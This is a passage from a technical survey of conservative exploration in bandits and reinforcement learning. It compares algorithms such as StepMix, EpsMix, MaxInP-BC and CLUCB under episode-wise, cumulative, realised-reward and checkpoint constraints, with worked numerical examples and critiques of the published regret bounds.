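Sometimes the learner doesn't have the baseline policy, only records of what it did. For example, an experienced manager may have placed a shop's orders without writing down a rule. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* covers this case. Its constraint requires every episode's expected return to be at least γ, so the learner doesn't need to know V_b. The allowed loss is κ = V_b − γ, where V_b is now the value of the unknown policy that produced the records.

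The learner first extracts a policy from the log with an existing offline algorithm, VI-LCB. VI-LCB works backwards from the last step of an episode and estimates the return of each action in each state. It then subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the action appears in the relevant part of the log, and picks the action with the highest remaining value. The penalty makes it unlikely to pick an action that looks good based on only two or three records.

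With n logged episodes, the extracted policy is worse than the original by at most about √(H⁵SA/n), up to constants and logarithms. The learner needs this loss to be at most κ/2, which requires

n ≥ 16c² · log²(2HSA/δ) · H⁵SA/κ²,

where c is a constant. The extracted policy then lies at least halfway between the floor and the original policy's value, and it serves as the baseline for StepMix, an algorithm that mixes a baseline with an optimistic policy inside each episode.

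Using up half the allowed loss increases the regret that the constraint adds. The main part of that regret is proportional to Δ_0/κ². Replacing κ with κ/2 and Δ_0 with Δ_0 + κ/2 multiplies this part by about 4 when κ is small, and by 5 when κ is half of Δ_0. A larger log reduces the increase, since four times as much data halves the bound on the loss.

Safety now also depends on the log. The guarantee splits the error probability δ equally between extraction and learning. When StepMix cannot yet certify any policy, it plays the extracted one. If that policy is below the floor, the early episodes break the constraint, and no test prevents this. StepMix uses the log only to extract this fallback policy and starts its model of the MDP with no data. Kazerouni and colleagues suggest also using the baseline's logged data in the confidence sets, but they warn that such data may determine θ only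 in the directions the baseline has tried.

The experiments used a random MDP with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, and a floor of 2.2. One log had 5,000 episodes and the other 8,000, far fewer than the theorem requires. No policy can earn more than 3, so κ is at most 0.8, and even with c and the logarithm set to 1, the formula gives more than 150,000 episodes. Learning still went about as well as it did with a given baseline, which suggests the theorem requires far more episodes than necessary.

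The learner with the larger log started from a better baseline and converged faster. The paper attributes this to the additional data, but a better policy also generated that log, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### When feedback shows only preferences

Every method so far estimates V_b from rewards, which preference feedback doesn't provide. In the problem that Deb and colleagues study, the learner chooses two items from a new set in each round, shows them to a user, and observes which one wins. Each item x has a hidden utility f(x), and x beats y with probability

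σ(f(x) − f(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two items have equal utilities, each wins half the time, and when their utilities differ by 1, the better one wins 73% of the time. Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change these probabilities.

The standard safety test can fail badly here even if the learner knows the baseline's exact utilities. To prove this, Deb and colleagues apply CLUCB's test to a problem with two items per round. Each item has utility ½ + gu, where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and g = (1 − α)/4. The baseline always picks the worse item, so no item the learner shows can violate the constraint.

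Comparisons reveal g but not the shared ½, which cancels out. The learner's confidence set therefore always allows for a shared part of 0, in which case no item is worth more than g. At α = 0.05, the learner can never certify more than about 0.24 for an exploratory round, while the known baseline utilities make the requirement at least 0.475. It therefore has to fall back on the baseline in at least 47.5% of rounds, however long it runs.

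The regret therefore grows in proportion to time. The proved minimum is only about 0.0017 per round, but the regret is closer to 0.04 per round if the learner falls back by showing the baseline against itself and does so in typical rounds.

The result applies only to the unmodified test. A learner that knows the baseline's utility can write a candidate's utility as the baseline's plus a difference, which it can learn from comparisons. Deb and colleagues give a test of this kind, in which the part common to both utilities cancels. But the test still requires the baseline's absolute utilities, which the learner can't get from preference data.

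### A constraint on scores

Their own constraint uses scores instead of absolute utilities. An item's score is the chance that it beats the best one available. The best item scores ½, since it ties with itself, and every other item scores lower. At all times, the scores of the better item in each displayed pair must add up to at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total score.

The known value of ½ gives the learner a fixed reference point. The slope of σ is never more than ¼, so an item whose utility is within c of the best has a score of at least ½ − c/4. The learner can therefore certify a score just by bounding the difference in utility.

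For utilities that are linear in d features, the algorithm MaxInP-BC does the following in each round:

1. It estimates the utilities from all past comparisons and discards every item that is certainly worse than another.
2. Among the remaining items, it proposes the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. That uncertainty also gives c, a bound on how far any remaining item can trail the best one.
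3. It adds ½ − c/4 to its certified budget and subtracts (1 − α) times the baseline's score. If the result is not negative, it shows the pair.
4. Otherwise, it falls back to the baseline and its most informative partner, and adds α times the baseline's score to the budget.

Suppose α = 0.05 and the baseline's score is 0.4, so the requirement is 0.38. A pair with c = 0.8 has a certified score of 0.3, which is 0.08 too low. Each fallback to the baseline scores 0.02 above the requirement, so the learner needs four fallbacks before it can try this pair. A pair with c below 0.48 can be tried without any.

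The fallback in step 4 is at least half as informative as the pair it replaces. The uncertainty between the two proposed items is at most the sum of their uncertainties relative to the baseline, so at least one item's uncertainty relative to the baseline must be at least half the uncertainty between the two.

The constraint does not apply to the worse item in each pair, so it gives users limited protection. Showing the baseline next to a terrible item counts as fully safe, although the terrible item does raise regret, which is based on the average of the two utilities.

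### What the score constraint costs

For the regret bound, let Δ_0 be the largest utility gap between the best item and the baseline, and let κ be α times the baseline's lowest possible score. With high probability, MaxInP-BC satisfies the constraint in every round, and its regret over n rounds is of order

d√n/m + Δ_0d²/(m²κ²),

up to logarithms. Here m is the smallest slope of σ over the possible utility differences. It enters because a comparison with a nearly certain outcome teaches very little. If utilities can differ by 3, then m is about 0.045 and 1/m² is about 490.

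The second term comes from the constraint and doesn't grow with n. Like CLUCB2's, it has κ² in the denominator. Deb and colleagues leave lower bounds open, so a better algorithm might avoid this.

The learner doesn't need exact baseline scores either. It can use an upper bound for the requirement and a lower bound for the fallback credit. The theorem holds even with the crudest choice, which sets the upper bound to ½, but in practice this makes the requirement much stricter. With a true score of 0.4 and α = 0.05, the requirement rises from 0.38 to 0.475, so a learner with no savings could show only pairs with c below 0.1. The theorem doesn't reflect this difference because its proof assumes the worst case. Any statistical bounds must cover the baseline's score in each round, so an average win rate isn't enough. Fallback comparisons contain information about the baseline's score, but Deb and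 colleagues leave learning it online to future work.

A second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, handles nonlinear utilities. It can't certify each pair separately, so it bounds its total regret so far and explores only when its accumulated credits are at least a quarter of that bound.

Plugging estimated scores into the test would not work, as Deb and colleagues show with a small example. Two items are equally good, so comparing them with each other gives an even split whether both score 0.4 or both score 0.25. A learner that wrongly believed both scored 0.4 could show the pair forever without discovering the error. Comparing either item with the baseline, which scores 0.4, would tell the two cases apart, because the item would win half the time if its score were 0.4 and a third of the time if it were 0.25.

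In the experiment with linear utilities, seven of the 50 items were better than the baseline. MaxInP-BC's cumulative score never fell below 0.991 of the baseline's, although α = 0.05 allowed it to fall to 0.95. This is partly because every fallback pair contains the baseline and so scores at least as well.

MaxInP-BC might be able to use more of its allowance if it revalued old decisions. It fixes each pair's credit at the bound from the round in which it showed that pair, and this practice greatly increased the number of fallbacks in Cheng's experiment.

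The theorems don't cover the versions that Deb and colleagues tested. They tuned the width of the confidence bounds on separate problems, and MaxInP-BC ran with 5% of the width its proof requires. When they varied α and the size of the problem, they checked for violations in the score ratio averaged over 50 runs. They found none for either conservative algorithm in any setting, but an average can stay above the floor even if some runs fall below it.

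## Stricter and looser versions of the constraint: every episode, every realised total, or fixed checkpoints

A hospital that uses a learner to choose treatments might count each patient as one episode. At α = 0.1, giving nine patients the baseline treatment builds up enough budget for the learner to give the tenth a worthless treatment, as in the earlier bandit examples. A better policy makes this problem worse because it builds up budget faster. With V_b = 0.5 and Δ_0 = 0.1, each episode of the best policy adds κ + Δ_0 = 0.15 to the budget, so after 10,000 such episodes the learner could give 3,333 patients in a row a worthless treatment and still comply.

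A learner that aims for low regret has no reason to do this deliberately. But once the learner has a large surplus, the safety test passes any policy, so it no longer protects patients from a treatment that looks good only because the learner knows little about it.

### A floor for every episode

Li, Huang and colleagues replace the running total with a separate floor for each episode in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner plays must satisfy

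V(π_t) ≥ γ.

For a fractional limit, γ = (1 − α)V_b, and the allowed loss is κ = V_b − γ as before. A learner that meets this floor also satisfies the cumulative constraint, but the reverse isn't true.

When the constraint applies to every episode, the learner can't carry a surplus from one episode into the next. A thousand baseline episodes give it data but don't allow it to do worse in the next one. In an ordinary bandit, they also leave every untried arm with a lower bound of 0. The learner therefore has to randomise, because it could never try a new arm if it had to choose one outright.

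StepMix does this inside the episode. The user supplies γ and a baseline policy. In each episode the learner does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from all its data, including the baseline episodes. (The rewards are known, for simplicity.)
2. It computes an optimistic policy, with exploration bonuses that are smaller where the value of the next state varies little.
3. It builds H + 1 candidate policies. Candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, so candidate H is the baseline and candidate 0 is the optimistic policy.
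4. It computes a lower confidence bound on each candidate's value.
5. It finds the candidate with the fewest baseline steps whose lower bound is at least γ. If this is candidate 0, it plays the optimistic policy. If no candidate passes, it plays the baseline.
6. Otherwise, it mixes the candidate that passed with the neighbour that has one baseline step fewer, choosing the probabilities so that the certified value is exactly γ.

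Suppose an episode has three steps, the floor is 0.45 and the lower bounds are as follows.

| Candidate | Steps under the baseline | Steps under the optimistic policy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Candidate 2 passes and candidate 1 doesn't. The learner gives candidate 1 a probability of (0.48 − 0.45)/(0.48 − 0.40) = 0.375, so it follows the baseline in the first step, takes the optimistic action with probability 0.375 in the second, and follows the optimistic policy in the third. Exploration therefore starts near the end of the episode and moves towards the beginning as the lower bounds rise.

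The lower bounds eventually rise above the floor γ. A policy that follows the baseline for h steps and then acts optimally is never worse than the baseline, so its value is at least κ above γ. These policies are fixed in advance, and the proof compares each candidate with its counterpart among them. This also helps with the earlier problem that the optimistic policy depends on the same data as the estimates.

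### The coin flip

EpsMix, the second algorithm of Li and colleagues, is simpler. At the start of each episode it chooses at random between the baseline and the optimistic policy and keeps to its choice until the end. If their lower bounds are L_b and L_o, and only the baseline passes, the optimistic policy gets a probability of

(L_b − γ)/(L_b − L_o).

With a floor of 0.45, a baseline certified at 0.5 and an exploratory policy certified at 0, the exploratory policy gets a probability of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. This rises to 0.5 once the learner can certify the exploratory policy at 0.4. If uncertainty about the baseline lowers L_b to 0.47 while the exploratory policy is still certified at 0, the probability falls to about 0.04.

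EpsMix meets this floor only on average over the coin flip. Nine patients in ten get the baseline treatment, and the tenth gets an untested treatment from the first step to the last. Once the coin has selected the untested treatment, the expected return for that episode may be 0. At this stage, EpsMix gives patients the untested treatment as often as a learner that saves up a budget does, except that it chooses them at random. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the selected policy may fall below the floor, and they therefore call EpsMix less conservative than StepMix.

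StepMix reduces this problem but does not remove it. It also flips a coin, at the one step where the two neighbouring candidates differ, and flipping it at the start of the episode would give the same results. In the table, 37.5% of episodes follow a policy certified at only 0.40. That is much better than 0, but when one action can ruin an episode, two neighbouring candidates may have very different returns. If an episode has only one step, as in a bandit, StepMix and EpsMix are the same algorithm.

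A stricter rule would require every policy in the mixture to meet the floor on its own. This would prevent all learning in an ordinary bandit, for the reason given above. The rule works only when actions resemble one another, as in linear bandits, where the learner can move away from a safe action in small steps.

### What the episode-wise floor costs

Over n episodes, the regret of both algorithms is of order

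√(H³SAn) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ_0 · (1/κ² + S/κ),

up to logarithms. The constraint therefore adds regret that doesn't grow with n. Li and colleagues describe the added term as matching the lower bound for the cumulative constraint up to a constant. But the 1/κ² part is 1 + Δ_0/κ times that bound, so the gap is wide when the constraint is strict. The S/κ part is larger still when S exceeds 1/κ, which at κ = 0.05 means more than 20 states.

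The stricter constraint may not cause this gap. Suppose a learner knows V_b and wants to try a policy whose certified value is d below the floor. Under the stricter constraint, it can choose randomly between that policy and the baseline, and it then plays the baseline d/κ times on average for each trial of the policy. Under the cumulative constraint, it needs the same number of baseline plays to offset the shortfall. If all the shortfalls come before the surpluses, the learner plays the baseline equally often under either constraint. The cumulative constraint requires fewer baseline plays only when an earlier surplus can offset a later shortfall.

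A more likely cause is that StepMix isn't given V_b, so it has to certify that the baseline itself is above γ, with a margin of only κ. With rewards about as noisy as a standard normal variable, estimating V_b to within κ at two standard errors takes (2/κ)² baseline plays, which is 1,600 at α = 0.1 and 160,000 at α = 0.01. The budget argument, which assumes V_b is known, gave 1,330 and 19,000.

A learner whose floor is a fraction of V_b rather than a fixed number could avoid this wait and start exploring in the first episode. If returns are never negative, it can play any policy with probability α and the baseline otherwise, and its expected return will be at least (1 − α)V_b, whatever V_b is.

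### General safety limits

Li and colleagues compare StepMix with OptPess-LP and DOPE, two algorithms for constrained MDPs that also start from a known safe policy and respect a limit in every episode. These algorithms solve a harder problem, because the limit can apply to a cost unrelated to the reward. The regret of OptPess-LP is of order √(H⁶S³An)/κ, and that of DOPE is of order √(H⁶S²An)/κ. Here κ is the distance between the safe policy's cost and the limit, so a small κ inflates the whole √n term.

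Later work has improved these rates but not removed the factor 1/κ. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) saves a factor of √H with DOPE+, which makes a smaller allowance for uncertainty in the transition probabilities. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists removing 1/κ as an open problem. The lower bound in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* suggests that the factor is unavoidable in some problems with a separate cost.

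In the algorithms of Kitamura and colleagues, the learner plays the safe policy only while it is unsure whether that policy is safe. In their bandit version, the number of such rounds is at most of order 1/κ², ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of features. This supports the explanation above for the 1/κ² in StepMix's bound.

Without a safe policy to start from, the learner can't avoid every violation. For this case, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) offers a looser guarantee that the share of episodes breaking a limit by more than any fixed amount approaches zero. This rules out a loophole that Yu and colleagues describe in guarantees on total violation, where a learner alternates between unsafe episodes and overly cautious ones that cancel them out.

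When the floor is below the baseline's value, a learner with low regret already meets this looser guarantee. Each episode below the floor adds more than κ + Δ_0 to the regret, so there can't be many of them. In the running example at α = 0.1, an unconstrained learner with a regret of 6,300 after a million rounds has been below the floor in at most 42,000 of them, or about 4%. Most of these come early, when a conservative learner is meant to prevent them.

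### Experiments with StepMix and EpsMix

Li and colleagues first tested their algorithms with a given baseline. They used random MDPs of the same size as in their test with logged data, and ran each setting ten times. Both algorithms followed the baseline at first and then converged to the best policy without falling below the floor, though EpsMix was slightly faster. An unconstrained optimistic algorithm also converged but fell below the floor in early episodes. Raising the floor delayed convergence, and a better baseline improved returns throughout.

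A second test used four states and two actions, and expressed the floor as a cost limit so that DOPE and OptPess-LP could be included. DOPE was the first to stop following the baseline but had much higher final regret than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP never stopped following the baseline, so its regret grew in proportion to time. None of the four algorithms broke the limit.

These are easy conditions for a conservative learner. The baseline chose actions at random, favouring those with higher true values but giving every action some chance. It therefore had coverage, and the learner could learn about all the alternatives from its episodes. The transition probabilities were also random, so a single bad action was unlikely to ruin the rest of an episode. The tests don't show how the algorithms behave when the baseline is deterministic or when mistakes are hard to undo.

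### Counting losses within an episode

Xu, Ma and colleagues object to the cumulative constraint for the same reason as Li and colleagues, but their alternative in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* applies to the actions the learner actually takes. For each action, they compare the value of following the baseline from the current state with the value of taking the action and then following the baseline. If the action lowers the value, the difference counts as a deficit. The deficits in an episode may never total more than a fixed limit η.

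Gains don't offset deficits, so if three actions in a row lose 0.03, gain 0.05 and lose 0.04, the deficit is 0.07 even though the net loss is only 0.02. A bad action's loss also counts in full whenever the learner takes it, even if the learner chose the action at random.

The algorithm also computes a new baseline after each episode, using pessimistic estimates from all the data so far. If the learner has found a treatment that works well, it can no longer use a much worse one, even if the original baseline would have.

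The algorithm keeps a running overestimate of the deficit. It follows the optimistic policy of UCBVI until this estimate exceeds η/2, then switches to the baseline for the rest of the episode. Xu and colleagues assume that no single action can add more than η/2 to the deficit, so the last exploratory action can't push the true deficit above η. This assumption excludes the most worrying case, an action that ruins the whole episode.

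Handing over creates a second problem. A learner that always explores at the start of an episode and then switches to the baseline may never explore states that come up only later, and its regret can grow in proportion to time. The algorithm records the state where it handed over. In the next episode, it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again, then resumes exploring. Once the optimistic policy has run for H steps in total, the algorithm joins those steps into one "meta-episode". UCBVI then learns from the meta-episode as if it had controlled a whole episode.

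The pieces fit together only if the optimistic policy resumes at the step where it left off. The printed rule instead uses the current step of the new episode, which would generally be different. The learner must also be able to reach the same state again, which is why the method needs the strong ergodicity assumption described earlier.

Xu and colleagues describe the extra regret from their constraint as a constant factor. This is accurate, but the factor can be large. The constraint adds a term of order (H³S/η) · √(AHn) to the regret bound. With ten steps, five states, η = 1 and a logarithmic factor of 10, the constants in the theorem make this term about 4,800 times as large as the leading term for UCBVI alone.

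In long runs, the constraint probably adds much less regret than the proof's bound allows. As the estimates improve, the estimated deficit of a whole optimistic episode should eventually stay below η/2. The learner then no longer hands over to the baseline, so the regret added by the constraint should be limited. The bound is larger because the proof divides the uncertainty summed over all episodes by η, including episodes that never came near the limit.

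In a simulation of sepsis treatment based on hospital records, the algorithm's regret levelled off at a similar rate to UCBVI's and that of the conservative UCBVI of Garcelon and colleagues. It satisfied the constraint "most of the time", while the other two violated it much more often. In a second simulation, of HIV treatment, which used neural networks to handle continuous states, the algorithm violated the constraint far less often than ordinary Q-learning. Its best return over 1,000 episodes was between 3.72 and 3.84 million, depending on η, compared with 3.82 million for Q-learning and 3.75 million for a purely conservative method. These differences are weak evidence of which method learns best, because the standard errors or deviations were up to 0.09 million.

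### When the learner may not lose anything

All these methods allow some loss in each episode. Harada, Kawase and Sumita (2025), in *Online Algorithms for Repeated Optimal Stopping*, prove that learning can become almost impossible if no loss is allowed. In their problem, a seller receives offers one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot, and the same kind of sale repeats for n rounds. The seller sees only the offers up to the one it accepts (semi-bandit feedback). In round t, its expected profit must be at least the baseline's, except with a probability of order 1/t.

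The proof needs only two offers. The first is always 0.5, and the baseline accepts it. The second is either 1 or 0, with a mean that is 1/log n above or below 0.5. If the mean is below 0.5, the seller can reject the first offer only about log n times in the whole run without breaking the guarantee. Telling the two cases apart requires seeing the second offer about log² n times. So when the second offer is better, the seller can't find out, and its regret is at least of order n/log n.

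StepMix learns from the same kind of feedback, since it sees only the states it visits. The difference between the two results is the allowed loss. In this example, a floor of 0.45 instead of 0.5 would let the seller reject the first offer with probability 0.1 in every round. With a million rounds, the second offer's mean differs from 0.5 by about 0.072, which takes roughly 190 observations to detect at two standard errors. The seller would have them after 1,900 rounds, at a regret of about 125. With an allowed loss of 1%, it would need 19,000 rounds and have a regret of about 1,400. The impossibility result gives regret of order n/log n, which is about 72,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

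Harada and colleagues conclude that a seller can meet a guarantee in every round and keep regret low only if it sees all the offers, including those it would have received after accepting one. This holds for their guarantee, which allows no loss, but not for floors in general. When the seller does see everything, their algorithm uses half of the past rounds to find a good stopping rule and the other half to compare it with the baseline. It switches to the new rule only when the estimated advantage exceeds the margin of error. For a fixed number of offers per round, its regret is of order √(n log n). The guarantee must still allow a small probability of failure. If it must hold with certainty, regret grows in proportion to n, because no finite amount of data rules out that the baseline is better.

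### Constraints on the rewards actually received

A company with a loan to repay needs actual revenue, whatever revenue it expected. Du and colleagues therefore require the rewards received by every round t to total at least (1 − α) · t · V_b with certainty. Their algorithm, GenCB, uses the test described earlier, which assumes that the next pull will earn nothing.

This constraint can make the learner less cautious than one on expected returns, even though it seems stricter. In the earlier example at α = 0.1, Conservative UCB could not certify any reward from 100 pulls of the 0.6 arm, so it needed 900 default plays to cover them. Those pulls bring in about 60, while the required minimum rises by 45. GenCB counts the full 60, so it needs no default plays to cover them. It can calculate its budget directly from the rewards it has received, whereas a learner with a constraint on expected returns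 has to infer its budget from noisy data.

Under a constraint on realised totals, a run of bad luck forces the learner back to the default arm even if it has chosen well. After a run of good luck, it may play arms that are much worse than the default, which a constraint on expected returns wouldn't allow.

The certainty requires a strong assumption, that the default arm gives a known, constant reward. Du and colleagues give the example of a bank deposit, with shares as the alternatives. They say the reward may also vary within a known interval, as long as it is always positive. But a positive reward isn't enough to guarantee the constraint from the first round, because a default reward below (1 − α)V_b in round one already breaks it. With V_b = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the default reward must never fall below 0.45.

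Zonlex can't meet this condition. If half of its visitors click and each click is worth 1, there is a 50% chance that the first visitor leaves without clicking, in which case even the current page violates the constraint.

Du and colleagues tested GenCB on bandits with 24 to 144 arms, whose means ranged from 0.8 down to 0.2, and a default reward of 0.7. GenCB's regret exceeded UCB's by an amount that stayed constant, and was much lower than Conservative UCB's. However, the two conservative algorithms satisfy different constraints, so part of the difference between them arises because GenCB can observe its budget directly.

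Another version of the constraint is for investors who dislike fluctuations. Each arm's score is ρ times its mean reward minus its variance, and the learner's score must stay above (1 − α) times the default's. The theorem requires ρ to be greater than 2/(αV_b), because switching between arms adds variance. With V_b = 0.5 and α = 0.1, ρ must exceed 40. The variance of a reward between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, so even the largest possible variance lowers the score no more than a drop of about 0.006 in the mean would. With ρ this large, the guarantee hardly protects against fluctuations.

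### Constraints checked only at set times

A manager may look at the figures only once a week. Garcelon and colleagues, in their work on bandits, require the cumulative constraint to hold only every T rounds. Their algorithm, CUCB2T, can then borrow against future baseline plays instead of saving up first. In round t, it plays a candidate if it could still comply at the next checkpoint by playing the default arm from then on:

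certified return after this play + κ · (rounds left until the checkpoint) ≥ (1 − α) · t · V_b.

With T = 1,000, V_b = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the learner could start with 100 trials that earn nothing. The remaining 900 default plays would bring in 450, exactly the required minimum. The share of trials that earn nothing is the same as before, but they all come at the start of the interval instead of being spread across it.

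If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the constraint adds no regret. At the first checkpoint, the learner is allowed to be up to κT behind the baseline. In the running example, an unconstrained learner is never more than about ξ²/(4Δ_0) = 100 behind, so it would comply without falling back to the baseline if T is at least 2,000 at α = 0.1, 20,000 at α = 0.01 or 200,000 at α = 0.001. A real learner needs longer intervals, because it relies on lower confidence bounds and so overestimates its losses. In the theorem of Garcelon and colleagues, the added regret likewise shrinks above a certain interval length and eventually reaches zero.

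The manager gives up protection between checkpoints. In the example with T = 1,000, Zonlex could go 100 rounds without any revenue. That may be acceptable if the company has cash reserves, but otherwise it defeats the purpose of the constraint. The method also relies on the default arm to make up the loss before the next checkpoint, so the learner has to know a lower bound on what that arm earns.

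In simulations with ten arms and 20,000 rounds, CUCB2T's extra regret over UCB fell as the interval between checkpoints grew. Some extra regret remained even with a single checkpoint at the end, because the learner still rejected some arms based on pessimistic estimates. Garcelon and colleagues also used a dataset of joke ratings to simulate recommending jokes to a new user over 100,000 rounds at α = 0.01. As the interval between checkpoints increased from 5,000 to 12,000 rounds, regret came closer to that of the unconstrained learner.

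The learner doesn't need to know the exact schedule if it knows the shortest possible interval between checkpoints, because it can plan for that. If the intervals are random, it should plan for a length that they almost always exceed, which is the δ/2 quantile. Garcelon and colleagues suggest the 1 − δ/2 quantile instead, but the danger is a checkpoint that comes early. If a checkpoint can come at any moment, the learner has to comply in every round, as under the original constraint.

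## Linear models, general function classes and deep reinforcement learning

Suppose Zonlex wants to choose a page for each visitor according to age, location, device and past purchases. The learner may never see the same combination twice. If it kept a separate confidence interval for every page and type of visitor, nearly all lower bounds would stay at 0. At α = 0.1, it could then explore in only one round out of ten, however long it ran. The same problem arises in an MDP for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously.

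The safety test needs a lower bound on the return of policies the learner has never run. This bound can come from a model that links different actions and contexts, or from old data reweighted to resemble what the new policy would have produced.

### Linear rewards

In the linear bandits of Kazerouni and colleagues, an action with features φ has expected reward θ·φ. Their algorithm CLUCB estimates the d unknown components of θ by least squares and surrounds the estimate θ̂ with a confidence ellipsoid, the set of all θ for which

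√((θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂)) ≤ β, where V = λI + Σφφᵀ.

The sum runs over the exploratory actions so far, and λ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable. After m exploratory actions, the radius β is about σ√(d log(m/δ)), where σ is the size of the noise. The margin of error for an action is β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ), which is small if the learner has often tried actions with similar features.

An action can have a narrow margin even if the learner has never tried it. Suppose actions have two features, and the learner has tried (1, 0) and (0, 1), 100 times each. Both have a margin of about β/10. An untried action with features (½, ½) has a margin of about β/14, because its reward is the average of the other two and the errors in their estimates partly cancel.

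For the safety test, let z be the sum of the features of all exploratory actions, including the candidate. Their lowest plausible total reward is

θ̂·z − β√(zᵀV⁻¹z).

CLUCB adds the known return of the fallback rounds and compares the total with the required minimum. As in Conservative UCB, the value assigned to old trials rises, because the test uses the latest θ̂ for every past action.

The regret proof again looks at the last fallback. After m exploratory rounds the certified shortfall is at most of order d√m · log m − m(κ + Δ_0), which has a peak. The number of fallbacks is therefore at most

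1 + 114d²(B√λ + σ)²/(κ(κ + Δ_0)),

times the square of a logarithm that does not contain the number of rounds. Here B is a bound on the length of θ, and κ and Δ_0 take their smallest values over all contexts. The extra regret is thus a constant, whereas the bound of Wu and colleagues for ordinary bandits grows logarithmically. (The printed theorem on fallbacks leaves κ out of the denominator. The printed regret theorem divides by κ + Δ_0 twice, a slip that Garcelon and colleagues noticed.)

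As with Conservative UCB, the constants are too large for the formula to be useful in planning. With four features, σ = 1, κ = 0.05 and Δ_0 = 0.1, it allows more than 240,000 fallbacks before the logarithm is included.

Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 actions with four random features each and used the tenth-best action as the baseline. On average over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds, CLUCB followed the baseline at first and then approached the regret of the unconstrained algorithm, sooner when α was larger. CLUCB had lower regret than the unconstrained algorithm in the first few rounds, because the latter tried some very poor actions. The unconstrained algorithm also broke the constraint in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially at small α, while CLUCB never broke it.

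### Counting rewards instead of estimates

Garcelon and colleagues improved CLUCB with the two changes described earlier for ordinary bandits. Their algorithm, CLUCB2, uses a single margin on the total reward received and chooses among all the actions that pass the test. It is unrelated to the algorithm of the same name that estimates the baseline's value.

The single margin helps more as the number of features grows. CLUCB's margin on past rewards is of order σ√(dm) because it must cover errors in all d components of θ. The total reward received differs from its expectation only by the summed noise, which is of order σ√m regardless of the number of features. With 100 features and 10,000 exploratory rounds, CLUCB deducts 1,000σ and the new test deducts 100σ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

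This improvement hardly shows up in the theory. The test still uses the ellipsoid for the candidate's own reward, which makes the bound depend on d again. Garcelon and colleagues prove a penalty of order d²Δ_0/κ². Its constant is smaller than CLUCB's, but its denominator lacks the Δ_0 term that reduces CLUCB's penalty. They also can't prove that the new test is tighter in every case.

Their linear experiment used 30 actions with 100 random features each, the sixth-best action as the baseline and α = 0.05. The new algorithm cut CLUCB's regret by at least 38% on each of the 70 problems. Nearly all of the gain came from how it chose among safe actions, and that change alone did as well as an oracle given the true means. The tighter margin had mattered more in ordinary bandits. In another test, with the third-best action as the baseline, the learner played a safe alternative to the optimistic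 action in 38.7% of the first 5,000 rounds. CLUCB would have played the baseline in those rounds and learned nothing.

In their simulation with joke ratings, which used 35 features per joke, the new algorithm had less than half of CLUCB's regret.

Counting received rewards also limits the damage a wrong model can do. CLUCB's certificate is valid only if rewards are linear. If the best linear model overestimates the rewards of the chosen actions by 0.03 on average, the certified total is 300 too high after 10,000 exploratory rounds, and more data won't correct it. The test of Garcelon and colleagues uses the model only for the next action. If that action turns out worse than predicted, the test counts its actual reward in the next round. So with rewards between 0 and 1, a wrong model can never push the learner more than 1 below the required total, as long as the margin for noise holds.

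### A floor in every round

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) requires the expected reward in every round to stay above a floor. One of its algorithms uses Thompson sampling, which replaces the optimistic choice with a randomized one.

To take a small step away from the baseline action x, a learner can play (1 − ρ)x + ρζ, where ζ is a random direction. Suppose the reward of ζ is never below −M. The mixture meets the floor whenever

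ρ ≤ κ/(V_b + M).

With V_b = M = 0.5 and α = 0.1, ρ can be at most 0.05. The effect of ζ on the reward is then a twentieth of its full size, so measuring it to the same relative accuracy takes 400 times as many observations, or 40,000 times as many at α = 0.01. The method also requires intermediate actions, which exist for prices or drug doses but not for landing pages.

A learner that chooses several items per round can also limit its risk by exploring with only some of them. For example, a shop that recommends ten equally good products could replace one with an unknown product and lose at most 10% of that round's reward. *Contextual Conservative Interleaving Bandits* (Takemura, 2023) studies this setting with features that change from round to round.

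*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama) covers general linear limits that apply in each round and need not refer to a baseline. Earlier methods had to solve computationally demanding optimisation problems in every round. This algorithm instead solves a randomly perturbed linear program. If it starts from a safe action, it never breaks the limit and has regret of order √(d³n).

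### Sharing what several learners find out

A company may have many related learning tasks at once, such as one per country. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) assumes that the parameter vectors of T such tasks all depend on the same r combinations of the d features, with r much smaller than d and T. Every task must meet a floor in every round.

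The algorithm, Safe-AltGDmin, divides the run into a few increasingly long stages. A run of 10,000 rounds has four, which end after 100, 1,000, about 3,200 and 10,000 rounds. In the first stage, the algorithm plays small random variations on each task's baseline. It then estimates the shared combinations by gradient descent and each task's weights by least squares, alternating between the two. From the second stage on, it plays the action that looks best for each task.

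These later stages have no safety test, because Lin and Moothedath prove that the estimates are already accurate enough to do without one. The best action is κ + Δ_0 above the floor, so choosing by estimates is safe if the errors for the best action and the chosen one add up to less than this gap. This requires enough data from the first stage, and a user who underestimates the amount gets no warning.

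They give the total regret as order √(rnT), compared with dT√n for separate learners, but this treats the largest singular value of the matrix of all task parameters as a constant. They also assume that every task's parameters stay above a fixed size, so this singular value must grow at least like √(T/r). Substituting that growth gives regret of order T√n, which is still proportional to the number of tasks but lacks the factor d.

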